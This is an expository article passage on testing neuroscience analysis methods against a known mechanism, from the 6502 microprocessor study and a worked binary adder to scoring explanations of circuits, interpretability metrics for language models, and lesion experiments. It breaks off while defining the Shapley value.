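# Neuroscience methods tested on computer systems whose mechanism is known

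## The microprocessor test and the mechanism it tries to recover

Neuroscientists use several methods to work out how a brain produces behaviour. They damage a part and see what the animal can no longer do. They record the electrical activity of single nerve cells while a stimulus changes, or record thousands of cells at once and look for patterns. But nobody has a full and correct account of how any brain works, even a fruit fly's, so a method may keep producing plausible but wrong explanations without anyone noticing. The computer scientist Eric Jonas writes on a project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, that researchers need the right data to judge their analysis algorithms, but need tested algorithms to judge the data.

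One way to test the methods neuroscientists use to explain brains is to apply them to a machine that people designed and already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this with the MOS 6502, a processor found in many home computers and game consoles of the late 1970s and 1980s. They studied the chip as they would a laboratory animal and compared what they found with its known mechanism, meaning its parts, their connections, what each part does and how together they produce the behaviour. The methods found many regular patterns in the wiring and the activity, many of them similar to those the same methods find in brains, but very few of these patterns helped to recover the mechanism.

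### Earlier versions of the test

Jonas told Science News that after an early presentation, several listeners said they had thought of the experiment ten years before but never got around to it (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, 2016).

Its best-known ancestor comes from cell biology. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) worried that researchers studying cell death, who published about 10,000 papers a year, seemed to understand their subject less as they gathered more facts. A school mathematics teacher had once recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution, so Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to fix a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They obtain many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music and traces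 it to a long extendable object, which is named the Most Important Component. A rival shows that some radios work without that object but need a piece of graphite, the Really Important Component. Someone then finds a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. Both components are aerials, and the switch selects the waveband. The biologists' experimental results are all correct, but they still don't know what an aerial does.

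Lazebnik blamed the language biologists use to describe their results. Their diagrams put a favourite protein in the middle and join it to everything else with arrows. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the value of each component, so a trained reader can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen and calculate what it will do.

In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) used a real device rather than a story. Their small Lego robot had two ultrasonic "eyes", each of which stimulated a different site in a dish of living cortical neurons. A computer steered the robot using a rule the team had written, which depended only on the order in which eight of the neurons fired their first spike (the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals). The robot drove around a walled arena for 1,500 seconds without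 hitting an obstacle.

The team next imagined a physiologist who does not know the rule and suspects that the information is carried by the total number of spikes across the network, regardless of which neurons fire them. They trained a classifier on those totals, counted in 5-millisecond steps, and it correctly identified the eye that had triggered the response about 90 per cent of the time on new data. By ordinary standards, the physiologist has found the neural code. Marom and colleagues call this inference "perfectly valid but wrong" because the totals carry the information but the robot never uses them. The example is limited as a test case because its designers knew the steering rule exactly but had no complete account of how the cultured neurons came to fire in that order.

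The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini brought computers into the discussion in a 2012 editorial. According to the blog post *Big ideas* (2012), he argued that the step from circuits to behaviour is too large to take at once. He made the comparison with a computer, whose hardware and on-screen programs reveal little about what it does. The useful description lies between them, in the algorithms, languages and operating systems. For the brain, he proposed recording many neurons in several regions during a well-defined behaviour and relating their responses to known factors. The blogger doubted that this would be enough, because electrode arrays sample neurons very sparsely and most analyses of their data were the same ones people had long applied to one neuron at a time.

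Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, borrows Carandini's setting and imagines a whole department investigating a desktop computer. One researcher tapes electrodes to the motherboard and finds high-frequency activity near the disk controller whenever the disk is busy. Others photograph the heat from each part and publish maps of the "network" for file access. A physiologist pushes a fine probe into the processor, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and declares the region a number area. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and establishes that the video card is necessary for video. After each discovery, Brown asks whether anyone has understood how the computer works. Brown argues that making sense of measurements requires a mechanistic theory of how the elements form functional units and how those units produce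 behaviour.

In Lazebnik's and Brown's stories, the author decides what the experiments find, so a defender of the methods could reply that the fictional researchers gave up early or had too little data. Jonas and Kording answered that objection by running the analyses on a system in which they could record everything.

### The chip, its map and its three games

The 6502 went on sale in 1975 for $25. It or a close variant powered the Apple I and II, the Commodore 64, the Nintendo Entertainment System and the Atari 2600. The Atari's version, the 6507, is practically the same chip in different packaging. The 6502's designers drew it by hand, and according to *Archaeology* magazine, the creator of the original schematic no longer knows where it is. Programmers knew the chip's instructions well, but someone had to recover the physical circuits that carried them out.

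James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, recovered the circuit of the 6502 microprocessor from photographs. Greg James dissolved the chip's plastic casing with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the bare chip through a microscope in 72 overlapping shots. He then stripped away upper layers with other acids and photographed what lay beneath. The team traced every wire and conducting region in the aligned pictures as a polygon. They identified a transistor wherever a wire of one material crossed a conducting region of another, and a connection wherever two layers met at a contact. This gave them a netlist, a complete list of the chip's components and their connections. A netlist is the chip's equivalent of a connectome, the complete map of physical connections that some neuroscientists hope to draw for brains. The team made only 8 errors among more than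 20,000 components and caught all of them while tracing.

James and colleagues used the netlist to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage of every wire. To check it, they reconstructed a second Atari chip, the Television Interface Adaptor (TIA), which turns the processor's output into a television picture, and connected the two simulations. Together they produced correct frames of Space Invaders and Pitfall. The slides of the team's talk point out that they could copy the processor this way without knowing anything about its instructions.

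Jonas and Kording used this simulation, which has 3,510 switching transistors. Another 1,018 transistors, which the reconstruction team could not see and inferred from the layout, only hold wires at a high voltage by default. Jonas and Kording wrote a faster version that simulates about a thousand clock cycles per second and produces roughly 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of running time. They chose three games as "behaviours", Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, because these reliably produced pictures. They also had a copy of Asteroids but dropped it. They simulated 10 seconds of each chosen game, which gave more than 250 frames per game.

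The games ran without a player because the simulation was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that handles the joystick. The recordings therefore show the console starting up and running by itself, which is a small part of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording accept this limit and compare it with the simple reaching tasks that dominate research on movement. They suggest that researchers may in future be able to run simpler, purpose-written programs on the chip to separate aspects of its computation, though neuroscientists currently cannot do this with living organisms.

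Most methods for analysing neurons take spikes as input, but a transistor doesn't spike; at each time step it is either on or off. Jonas and Kording therefore counted every switch from off to on as a spike. A transistor whose successive states are off, off, on, on, off, on has spiked twice, at the third step and at the sixth. They could instead have analysed the voltages on the wires, which would correspond to measuring the voltage across a neuron's membrane, but physiologists usually work with spikes. The conversion loses information, because a transistor that stays on for a long time, holding a path open throughout, registers only one spike, at the start. Jonas and Kording concede that the procedure may be artificial, but add that spikes are also only an approximate summary of what a neuron does.

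In other respects, the chip should be easy to study. It has one physical type of switching transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It behaves identically on every run, and an experimenter can record or alter any part of it. Critics immediately disputed whether it resembles a brain closely enough for the results to apply to brains.

### How the processor works

A transistor in the 6502 is a switch with three terminals. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. A few transistors make a logic gate, a circuit whose output is 1 or 0 (high or low voltage) depending on its inputs. A NAND gate has two switches in a row between its output wire and ground, plus one of the default transistors that hold the wire high. Its output drops to 0 only when both switches are on. Reversing that output gives an AND gate, which outputs 1 only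 when both inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

These three types of gate can do arithmetic. The slides for a talk on the project, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, show the usual example, a circuit that adds two bits, A and B, and a carry bit, C, from the column to the right. The textbook form of this adder has five gates. One XOR gate compares A with B, and a second compares that result with C to give the sum digit. One AND gate outputs 1 when A and B are both 1. Another outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and C is also 1. The OR gate sends a carry to the next column if either AND gate outputs 1.

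| A | B | C | XOR of A and B | AND of A and B | Second XOR (sum) | Second AND | OR (carry out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

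The 6502 handles numbers as bytes, groups of eight bits, so it needs eight one-bit adders in a chain. To add 3 (00000011) and 5 (00000101), the rightmost adder receives 1 and 1, writes 0 and passes a carry to the next adder. The next two adders each receive a single 1 plus the carry, so they also write 0 and pass a carry on. The fourth receives only the carry and writes 1. The answer is 00001000, which is 8. This chain sits in the arithmetic logic unit, the part of the processor that adds, subtracts and compares.

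Registers hold the numbers that the arithmetic unit works on and the results it produces. Each register is a row of circuits that stores one byte until something overwrites it. The most heavily used, the accumulator, receives the results of arithmetic. A few status bits record facts such as whether the last addition overflowed. A clock signal that switches regularly between high and low keeps these parts in step, so that a register takes in a new value only once the circuits feeding it have settled. James and colleagues drove their entire simulation by switching that one input on and off.

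What the processor does in a given cycle depends on the program, a list of instructions in memory outside the chip. Each instruction is one or more bytes. On the 6502, the byte 01101001 means "add the next byte of the program to the accumulator". The processor first fetches the instruction from memory. The instruction decoder, a large block of logic gates, then converts it into control signals. These open some paths on the chip and close others, so that the accumulator and the next byte feed the arithmetic unit and the unit's output feeds the accumulator. The processor then fetches the next instruction, which might store the answer in memory, or jump to a different place in the program if the answer was zero.

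Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall are each a long series of such steps. No part of the chip is built for a particular game or character. All three games use the same adders, and they differ in the instructions on their cartridges.

Engineers cannot think about every detail of a chip at once. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena in terms of neuron activity* (2024) explains that, for computers in general, hierarchies of description let a person follow an operation from end to end as an exchange between a few large modules. That account is short enough to hold in mind but approximate. A person can make it more precise by describing the parts of a single module, but can then no longer follow the whole operation. For the 6502, the levels run from transistors to gates, from gates to adders and registers, from those to the arithmetic unit and the decoder,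 and finally to the cycle of fetching and executing instructions. A correct explanation of the chip should include these levels and show how each one produces the next.

### What would count as understanding it

Jonas and Kording wanted a standard for judging their results, and they discuss two. One comes from the vision scientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio, who separated three kinds of question about any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out those steps. For the adder, the problem is to add three one-digit binary numbers. The algorithm is to combine A and B first and then bring in the carry. The implementation is a particular arrangement of transistors. The levels are partly independent.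 A carry is due whenever at least two of the three inputs are 1, so a designer could instead test each pair of inputs with its own AND gate and combine the three answers. This different algorithm would give the same outputs in all eight cases, so someone who observed only inputs and outputs could answer the computational question completely but could not tell which of the two designs was used.

The other standard, Lazebnik's, is that one understands a thing when one can repair it. At the end of the radio story, Lazebnik asks whether the catalogue of parts, connections and removal experiments would help to repair the radio. It sometimes would. If a component that is red in working radios is black and smells burnt in this one, replacing it will probably fix the radio. But if several adjustable components have drifted out of tune, neither their appearance nor their connections will show it,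 and the biologists would need extraordinary luck to fix the radio.

Repair is a fairly weak test of understanding. The researchers in Brown's tale compare 25 healthy computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, learn to spot the fault from heat measurements, and could presumably order a new controller without knowing what a disk controller does. Jonas and Kording add a more demanding version, in which understanding a region means describing its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for a synthetic part to replace it. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (Krauss and Schilling, 2020) credits this formulation to Lazebnik, but it does not appear in his radio essay.

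Even a working replacement does not prove that we understand the original. *Archaeology* reports that an enthusiast loaded the 6502's netlist into a programmable chip, plugged that into an old Atari and ran games on it. Brown, paraphrasing the physicist Richard Feynman, suggests that if we cannot recreate something then perhaps we have not understood it. That may well be right, but a wire-by-wire copy works whether or not anyone can say why. This is why Jonas and Kording emphasise a description of the transformation.

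Researchers are still discussing what it means to understand a brain, and Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to help create a new definition of "understanding" for the study of brain wiring. The standard for a processor is much less disputed. Jonas and Kording ask how circuit elements give rise to computation, and most computer science undergraduates learn the answer. A finding counts to the extent that it leads towards statements such as "these transistors form an adder" or "this byte connects the accumulator to the arithmetic unit". Many true findings don't lead towards such statements. For example, across the adder's eight possible inputs, the gate that produces the sum and the gate that produces the carry are each on four times, so anyone who measured only how active they are would conclude that they do the same job.

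## How an explanation is scored against a known mechanism

Jonas and Kording gave no overall score for how much of the 6502's mechanism their methods recovered. They reported numbers for some methods, such as how many transistors stop a game from starting when disabled, or how closely a summary of the chip's activity follows each of 25 signals with a known purpose. They judged the rest against textbook knowledge. For example, one analysis suggested which regions of the chip influence which others, and they wrote that some of its findings were true and others "less true".

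This was enough for their conclusion, because the results fell so far short of a textbook description. It is less useful for comparing two methods or telling whether a new version of a method is an improvement. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, also warns that researchers who know the answer may credit a method with findings that came partly from what they already knew. Jonas and Kording's analysis left some room for this bias. They summarised the chip's activity as six signals because six gave the most interpretable results, then compared each with all 25 known signals. The best of these 150 correlations could be high by chance. But any such bias would have favoured the methods, which makes their poor results more convincing.

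Lindsay recommends choosing the analyses and systems in advance, perhaps registering the plan publicly, and then reporting every result. Lindsay also proposes four grades of success. An analysis gets the lowest grade if it produces nothing interpretable, the next if it offers some intuition, the third if it suggests a specific new experiment, and the highest if someone runs that experiment and the result confirms the prediction. These grades work even for a system that nobody understands yet. When the mechanism is known, researchers can also calculate an agreement score, which measures how closely a method's output matches the mechanism.

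### The adder and a variant with the same outputs

The adder is small enough that an explanation of it can be scored by hand. Its five gates are P = A XOR B, G = A AND B, H = P AND C, SUM = P XOR C and CARRY = G OR H. The eight possible inputs are equally likely.

A designer could build the circuit with (A OR B) in place of P as an input to H, so that H = (A OR B) AND C. This variant needs one extra OR gate, and P now feeds only SUM.

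| A | B | C | P | G | H in the adder | H in the variant | SUM | CARRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

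The two versions of H differ only when all three inputs are 1. In that case G is on, so CARRY is 1 with either version, and behaviour alone cannot show which circuit is in use.

The number of alternative explanations for a trained network can be very large. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny neural network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these allowed about 536 different readings of its units as logic gates. They repeated the experiment with networks of several sizes and found none that had only one such reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of readings but did not eliminate the problem. An explanation of a designed chip is easier to score because the design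 specifies which gates the chip contains.

### Scoring connections

An explanation of a circuit can make claims about which parts matter, which parts are connected, what each part does, and what would happen if someone changed the circuit. Each kind of claim needs its own measure, because an explanation may be right about one and wrong about another.

Connections are the simplest to score. Of the ten possible pairs of gates in the adder, four have a wire between them: P–H, P–SUM, G–CARRY and H–CARRY. If a method names some pairs as connected, then

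precision = connected pairs it names ÷ all pairs it names

recall = connected pairs it names ÷ all connected pairs

A method that names P–H, P–SUM, G–CARRY and G–H is right about three of its four pairs, so its precision is 0.75. It finds three of the four wires, so its recall is also 0.75. Both measures are needed because either is easy to raise alone. Naming all ten pairs gives perfect recall, and naming only the pair that seems most certain may give perfect precision.

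A precision of 0.75 means little unless we know what precision guessing would achieve. The chance level for precision is the share of true cases among all the candidates (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). Four of the ten candidate pairs in the adder are true wires, so the chance level is 0.4. If the method must also identify the signal's direction, there are 20 candidates and four right answers, so the chance level falls to 0.2. Someone who picks four of the ten pairs at random will get at least three right about 12 per cent of the time, so one good result on such a small circuit is weak evidence.

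In a large circuit the chance level is usually far lower. Suppose each of the 6502's 3,510 switching transistors connected directly to ten others. Only about 0.3 per cent of all pairs would then be connected, and a precision of 0.1 would be well above chance. Accuracy, the share of all pairs that a method classifies correctly, would be useless here, since a method that found no connections would score 99.7 per cent. Saito and Rehmsmeier show the same effect on a smaller scale with two sets of 20 items, one with ten true cases and one with five. The same classifier has an accuracy of 0.6 on both sets, but its precision is 0.6 on the first and 0.33 on the second.

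Many methods give each possible connection a strength instead of a yes or no, so the result depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses for counting a connection as real. One measure that avoids this choice is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real connection gets a higher strength than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 on average for random strengths, however rare the real connections are. *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of neural networks with built-in circuits, uses this measure. It is still worth testing random strengths rather than assuming they will score 0.5. In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), they scored 0.44 on a network of this type, averaged over three attempts.

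### Scoring what the parts do and how much they matter

One can score a claim about what a gate does by comparing the claimed truth table with the real one. A wrong claim can score well on this measure too. OR and XOR agree on three of four rows, so an explanation that calls the XOR gate P an OR gate scores 75 per cent. The claim that G is always off also scores 75 per cent, because G is off for six of the eight inputs.

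Recording every gate in the intact adder on every input would not show whether CARRY is an OR gate or an XOR gate. The two give different outputs only when both inputs are 1, and CARRY never receives two 1s because G and H are never on together. To tell which it is, an experimenter would have to force G and H on at the same time.

How much each part matters is a question of degree. A part's causal contribution is how much it adds to performance, measured by intervening on it alone and together with others. A method's estimates may be in different units from the true contributions, so it makes sense to compare the two orderings. If there are n parts and d is the difference between a part's estimated rank and its true rank, the rank correlation is

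ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orderings of the parts agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five gives 0.9. If several parts contribute equally, they share the average of their ranks, and the researcher calculates an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

Random orderings have an average rank correlation of 0, but the correlations vary widely when there are few parts. Their standard deviation is 0.5 for five gates, so a method could easily score 0.5 on the adder by chance. For 3,510 transistors it is about 0.017, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be hard to attribute to chance, though the ordering would still be poor. The chance baseline shows whether a method has found anything at all, which is a much lower standard than recovering the mechanism.

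### Predicting the effect of interventions

The remaining measure asks whether an explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the circuit:

intervention error = wrong predictions ÷ all predictions

If the outputs are continuous quantities, the average size of the error can take the place of this count.

Suppose someone has the adder but believes it is the variant, and predicts both outputs for all eight inputs with each of the five shared gates forced to 0 in turn. Only three of the 80 predictions are wrong, an error rate of under 4 per cent, although the explanation has the mechanism of the carry wrong. The error rate is low partly because most interventions leave most outputs unchanged. Someone who knew only the adder's normal behaviour, and predicted that no intervention would change anything, would make 18 errors, so the sensible baseline is 18 rather than the 40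 expected from random guessing.

The score also depends on which interventions the experimenter chooses. All three mistakes come from forcing P or G to 0, so the wrong explanation would have scored perfectly if the experimenter had tested only H, SUM and CARRY.

Mueller and colleagues use a version of this measure for language models. Suppose the explanation is that a model adds two-digit numbers by computing a carry, and that particular internal activity represents the carry. The experimenter gives the model 17 + 25 but replaces that activity with the activity recorded during 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the explanation is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps in which the model's answer matches the prediction.

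This test can distinguish the adder from its variant, which behaviour alone cannot do, but more than one explanation can pass it. Méloux and colleagues applied it to two candidate algorithms for their small XOR network. Both passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network's internal activity in 159 different ways. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Several explanations may be equally useful for predicting and controlling the network, but a perfect score on this test is not enough to establish which steps the network takes.

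### A definition of reverse engineering based on interventions

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, formally define reverse engineering in terms of intervention. They start from Lazebnik's repair standard and add that the explanation must summarise the system in few bits while keeping enough about how it works to show how to change it.

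Their system is a network of nodes. At each time step, every node computes a function of its own stored symbol, the symbols of the nodes that feed it and possibly one symbol of outside input. A single intervention changes the function of one node at one time step. The investigator may inspect the whole network and every function in it, and must then write a program of at most M bits. Given a target behaviour from an agreed list, the program must return the smallest set of interventions that achieves it, or report that there is no solution if L interventions are not enough. The program may test up to Q sets of interventions on the real system before it answers.

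The limit on length stops the investigator from storing a complete simulation or a table of every possible intervention. A wire-by-wire copy of the 6502 would fail if M were small enough. Requiring the smallest set of interventions also rules out the shortcut of replacing the whole system with a new one that behaves as desired.

The smallest intervention that produces a target behavior depends on a circuit's internal design. Suppose the goal is to make SUM copy C and make CARRY 1 only when A and B are both 1. In the adder, forcing P to 0 is enough, because P feeds both SUM and H. In the variant, no single gate influences both outputs, so the smallest solution changes two gates. Gurushankar and Grover make a similar point about the brain's reward network. They imagine two groups of neurons with opposite effects on two other regions. The smallest intervention may involve one site or two, depending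 on whether one of those regions receives the difference or the ratio of the groups' signals, even though the qualitative description ("one group excites, the other inhibits") is the same in both cases.

They also work through cases where the definition can be met. In one, a message travels along the diagonal of an N × N grid of nodes. To divert it to any other node, the program needs only the rule "step back towards the diagonal" and enough memory to store a pair of coordinates. That memory grows with the logarithm of N, whereas a simulation of the grid would have to track all N² nodes.

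If nodes can hold infinitely many symbols, no algorithm can reverse engineer every system in this sense, even with no limit on M. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. An algorithm that correctly answered "no interventions needed" would be deciding such a property. The result doesn't apply to systems with finitely many symbols, such as the adder and the 6502, and it doesn't rule out reverse engineering many particular systems with infinitely many.

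The definition has a weakness as a general standard, which its authors acknowledge. It calls for few interventions because each one in a brain may require surgery, but in an artificial network, changing a thousand connections takes hardly more effort than changing one. Even so, finding the smallest change in an artificial network is a demanding test of whether someone knows how the parts work together.

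### How a score can mislead

A high score is evidence for an explanation only if a bad explanation would have scored lower. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checked this for a popular method of scoring explanations of language models. Researchers break down a model's internal activity into "features", and a language model writes a short description of what activates each one. Another language model, the scorer, reads the description and some text snippets with certain words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the description. In some snippets the marks show where the feature was active, and in the others a program has placed them on text where the feature was inactive. Researchers take the description to be good if the scorer can tell the two kinds of snippet apart.

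Across 1,001 stored runs of this test on the language model GPT-2 small, the scorers had an average accuracy of 0.838, where guessing would give 0.5. Chen compared them with a rule that only counts the marks and ignores the description and the text, and the rule reached 0.969. It works because the program put the same number of marks on every false snippet in a run, usually more than the real snippets had. False snippets averaged 3.6 marks and real ones 1.9.

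This comparison favours the rule, because Chen gave it the number of marks in the false snippets. But a version that worked from the unlabelled marks scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the scorers. On 27 runs with another model, Gemma, the difference between that version and the scorers was too uncertain to show which did better.

When Chen rebuilt the snippets so that both kinds had matching marks, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of the one original scorer that Chen could rerun barely changed, so the scorers may not have been counting marks. Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong, although the test for this was weak, because it also missed an artificial cue that Chen had planted in the data. A score of 0.838 on these snippets is still weak evidence of a description's quality, because a rule that doesn't use the description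 can score higher.

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence only if it is higher than the best score from a pre-specified set of rules that ignore the explanation, and if it loses this advantage when the scorer receives a shuffled explanation. On snippets that Chen cut at random positions to remove cues such rules could use, one commercial scorer's predictions of a feature's activity had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity, compared with 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled.

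The first check raises the standard for the adder too. Randomly guessing its wires gives a precision of 0.4, but someone who knows only that SUM and CARRY are the outputs could guess that each of the other three gates connects to both. Three of those six guesses are right, so this rule has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.75 without any recording or experiment. A method with a precision of 0.5 is therefore no more precise than guessing from the output labels alone.

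Scoring only an explanation's components, and not the connections between them, can also inflate its score. An explanation of the variant that lists all its gates but keeps the adder's wire from P to H would get a perfect score on gates despite the wrong wire. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this problem in language models. Scoring by component restores connections that the method never selected, which makes incomplete circuits look nearly complete. The gap between component-level and connection-level accuracy grew from 0.22 to 0.85 as the models got larger.

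Researchers who study language models often can't calculate precision or recall, because they don't know the true circuit. They commonly measure faithfulness instead. They keep the proposed circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and check how much the output changes. A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still differ greatly from the one other researchers have found. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a test in which three related methods proposed circuits for a well-studied task in GPT-2 small. All three scored perfectly on one measure of faithfulness but found only 60 to 67 per cent of the components that earlier researchers had identified.

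Faithfulness sometimes ranks circuits in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and checked which better reproduced the full model's answers on new inputs. For circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models, the less accurate circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. In networks with a known mechanism, some worse circuits outscored the true one. The researchers attribute these errors to the replaced signals, which put the remaining parts in conditions that would never occur in the intact network. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. But their test also compares only answers, so it would not detect a circuit that gives the right answers by a different mechanism, as the adder's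 variant does.

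## Lesions: disabling parts one at a time and several at once

Lesioning a component means disabling it, or fixing its state, and seeing what behaviour changes. Neurologists study the lesions that strokes and injuries leave in patients, and experimenters make their own in animals with surgery, drugs or light. Doing the same to an artificial neural network is called ablation. Lesions stand out among the methods because they are interventions. A recording may show that a region is active whenever an animal sees something, but that activity could be a side effect. If the animal goes blind when someone destroys the region, its vision depended on something there.

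The simplest conclusion from a lesion is that the damaged part was necessary for whatever the animal can no longer do. A more careful experimenter also checks what the animal can still do. If damage to one region removes speech but not vision, and damage to another removes vision but not speech, neurologists call this a double dissociation. They usually conclude that the two abilities are independent and that each belongs to the region whose damage removes it. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, explain that even this inference can fail because brain regions interact, so a deficit may only show that the damaged region took part in the function.

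The adder has the same problem. Holding the SUM gate at 0 spoils only the sum, and holding H at 0 spoils only the carry. This is a perfect double dissociation, but the two outputs are not independent, because both depend on P.

### Every transistor in turn

Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor separately, each time in an otherwise intact copy of the same system, which no neurologist can do. They forced the transistor's controlling input high, which leaves it permanently on, and then started each of the three games. If the console never drew the first frame, they counted the transistor as necessary for that game.

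| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of all 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| One | 186 | 5.3% |
| Two | 200 | 5.7% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44.4% |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's total, so one of them is probably off by one.

By the usual logic of lesions, each of the 186 transistors in the second row is specific to one game, and Jonas and Kording raise the possibility of a Donkey Kong transistor. They call the finding "grossly misleading", however, because all three games use the same adders and other simple circuits.

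The NAND gate shows how a part with no connection to Donkey Kong can look specific to it. If one of the gate's two switches sticks on, the gate responds only to the other input, and its output is wrong for just one of the four input combinations, when the stuck switch should be off and the other is on. A game will start normally if it never produces that combination before its first frame, or never depends on the result. A "Donkey Kong transistor" is therefore one whose fault happens to matter to the instructions that Donkey Kong runs while starting up, and not to those of the other two games. If a programmer rewrote the opening of Donkey Kong with different instructions, the transistor could stop being specific to the game without any change to the chip. The type of lesion also matters, because if the same switch were forced off, the gate would fail when both inputs were 1, and a different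 set of games might crash.

The experiment also measured behaviour very coarsely. Each of the three games either started or failed, so there were only eight possible patterns of results, and 89 per cent of the transistors fell into two of them. Eight patterns are too few to distinguish adders, registers and the many control circuits of the decoder. The 1,565 transistors whose loss appeared harmless may include some that a game needs only after the first frame and some that these three games never use.

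Jonas and Kording expect that lesions would have told them more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step.

### The same experiment on the adder

The adder is a good place to try this suggestion because it performs one operation. The table shows what happens to CARRY when an experimenter holds one gate at 0 or 1 and runs all eight inputs. Inputs are written in the order A, B, C.

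| Gate | Errors in CARRY when held at 0 | Inputs affected | Errors in CARRY when held at 1 | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 of 8 | 110, 111 | 4 of 8 | 000, 001, 010, 100 |
| H | 2 of 8 | 011, 101 | 4 of 8 | 000, 001, 010, 100 |
| P | 2 of 8 | 011, 101 | 1 of 8 | 001 |

G detects that A and B are both 1, P detects that exactly one of them is, and H combines P with the incoming carry. An experimenter who holds each gate at 0 and counts the errors would miss these differences and report that the three gates do the same job, or at least matter equally. Holding each gate at 1 gives 4 errors for G, 4 for H and 1 for P, which makes P look the least important. Both sets of counts are correct, but they differ because the first measures how often the correct output depends on a gate being on, and the second how often it depends on the gate being off.

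Lesion results depend on the task, even in a circuit this small. If the adder only handles the rightmost column of a sum, where no carry comes in, C is always 0 and H is therefore always off. Holding H at 0 then changes nothing, so the experimenter would list it as having no function.

Spare parts cause a different problem. Suppose a designer adds a second copy of G, and CARRY comes on if either copy or H is on. Holding one copy at 0 leaves CARRY correct in all 8 cases, because the other copy still works. Holding both at 0 makes CARRY wrong in 2 of the 8. Someone who holds parts at 0 one at a time would therefore conclude that neither copy matters. The spare doesn't protect against the kind of lesion used on the chip, though, because holding either copy at 1 still makes CARRY wrong in 4 cases.

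Brains have arrangements like this. *Methods matter*, a primer on disabling brain tissue in animals, describes two structures in the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

Damaging both copies of G shows that the pair matters, but not how much credit each copy should get. That credit can be assigned using the Shapley value, a rule game theorists devised to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

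Suppose every part starts out disabled and someone restores the parts one by one in a random order. Each part earns whatever improvement in performance follows its own return. Its Shapley value is its average earnings over all possible orders:

γᵢ = (1 ÷ n!) × sum over all orders R of [v(Sᵢ(R) and i) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

Here n is the number of parts, Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come back before part i in the order R, and v is the system's performance when only the listed parts work.

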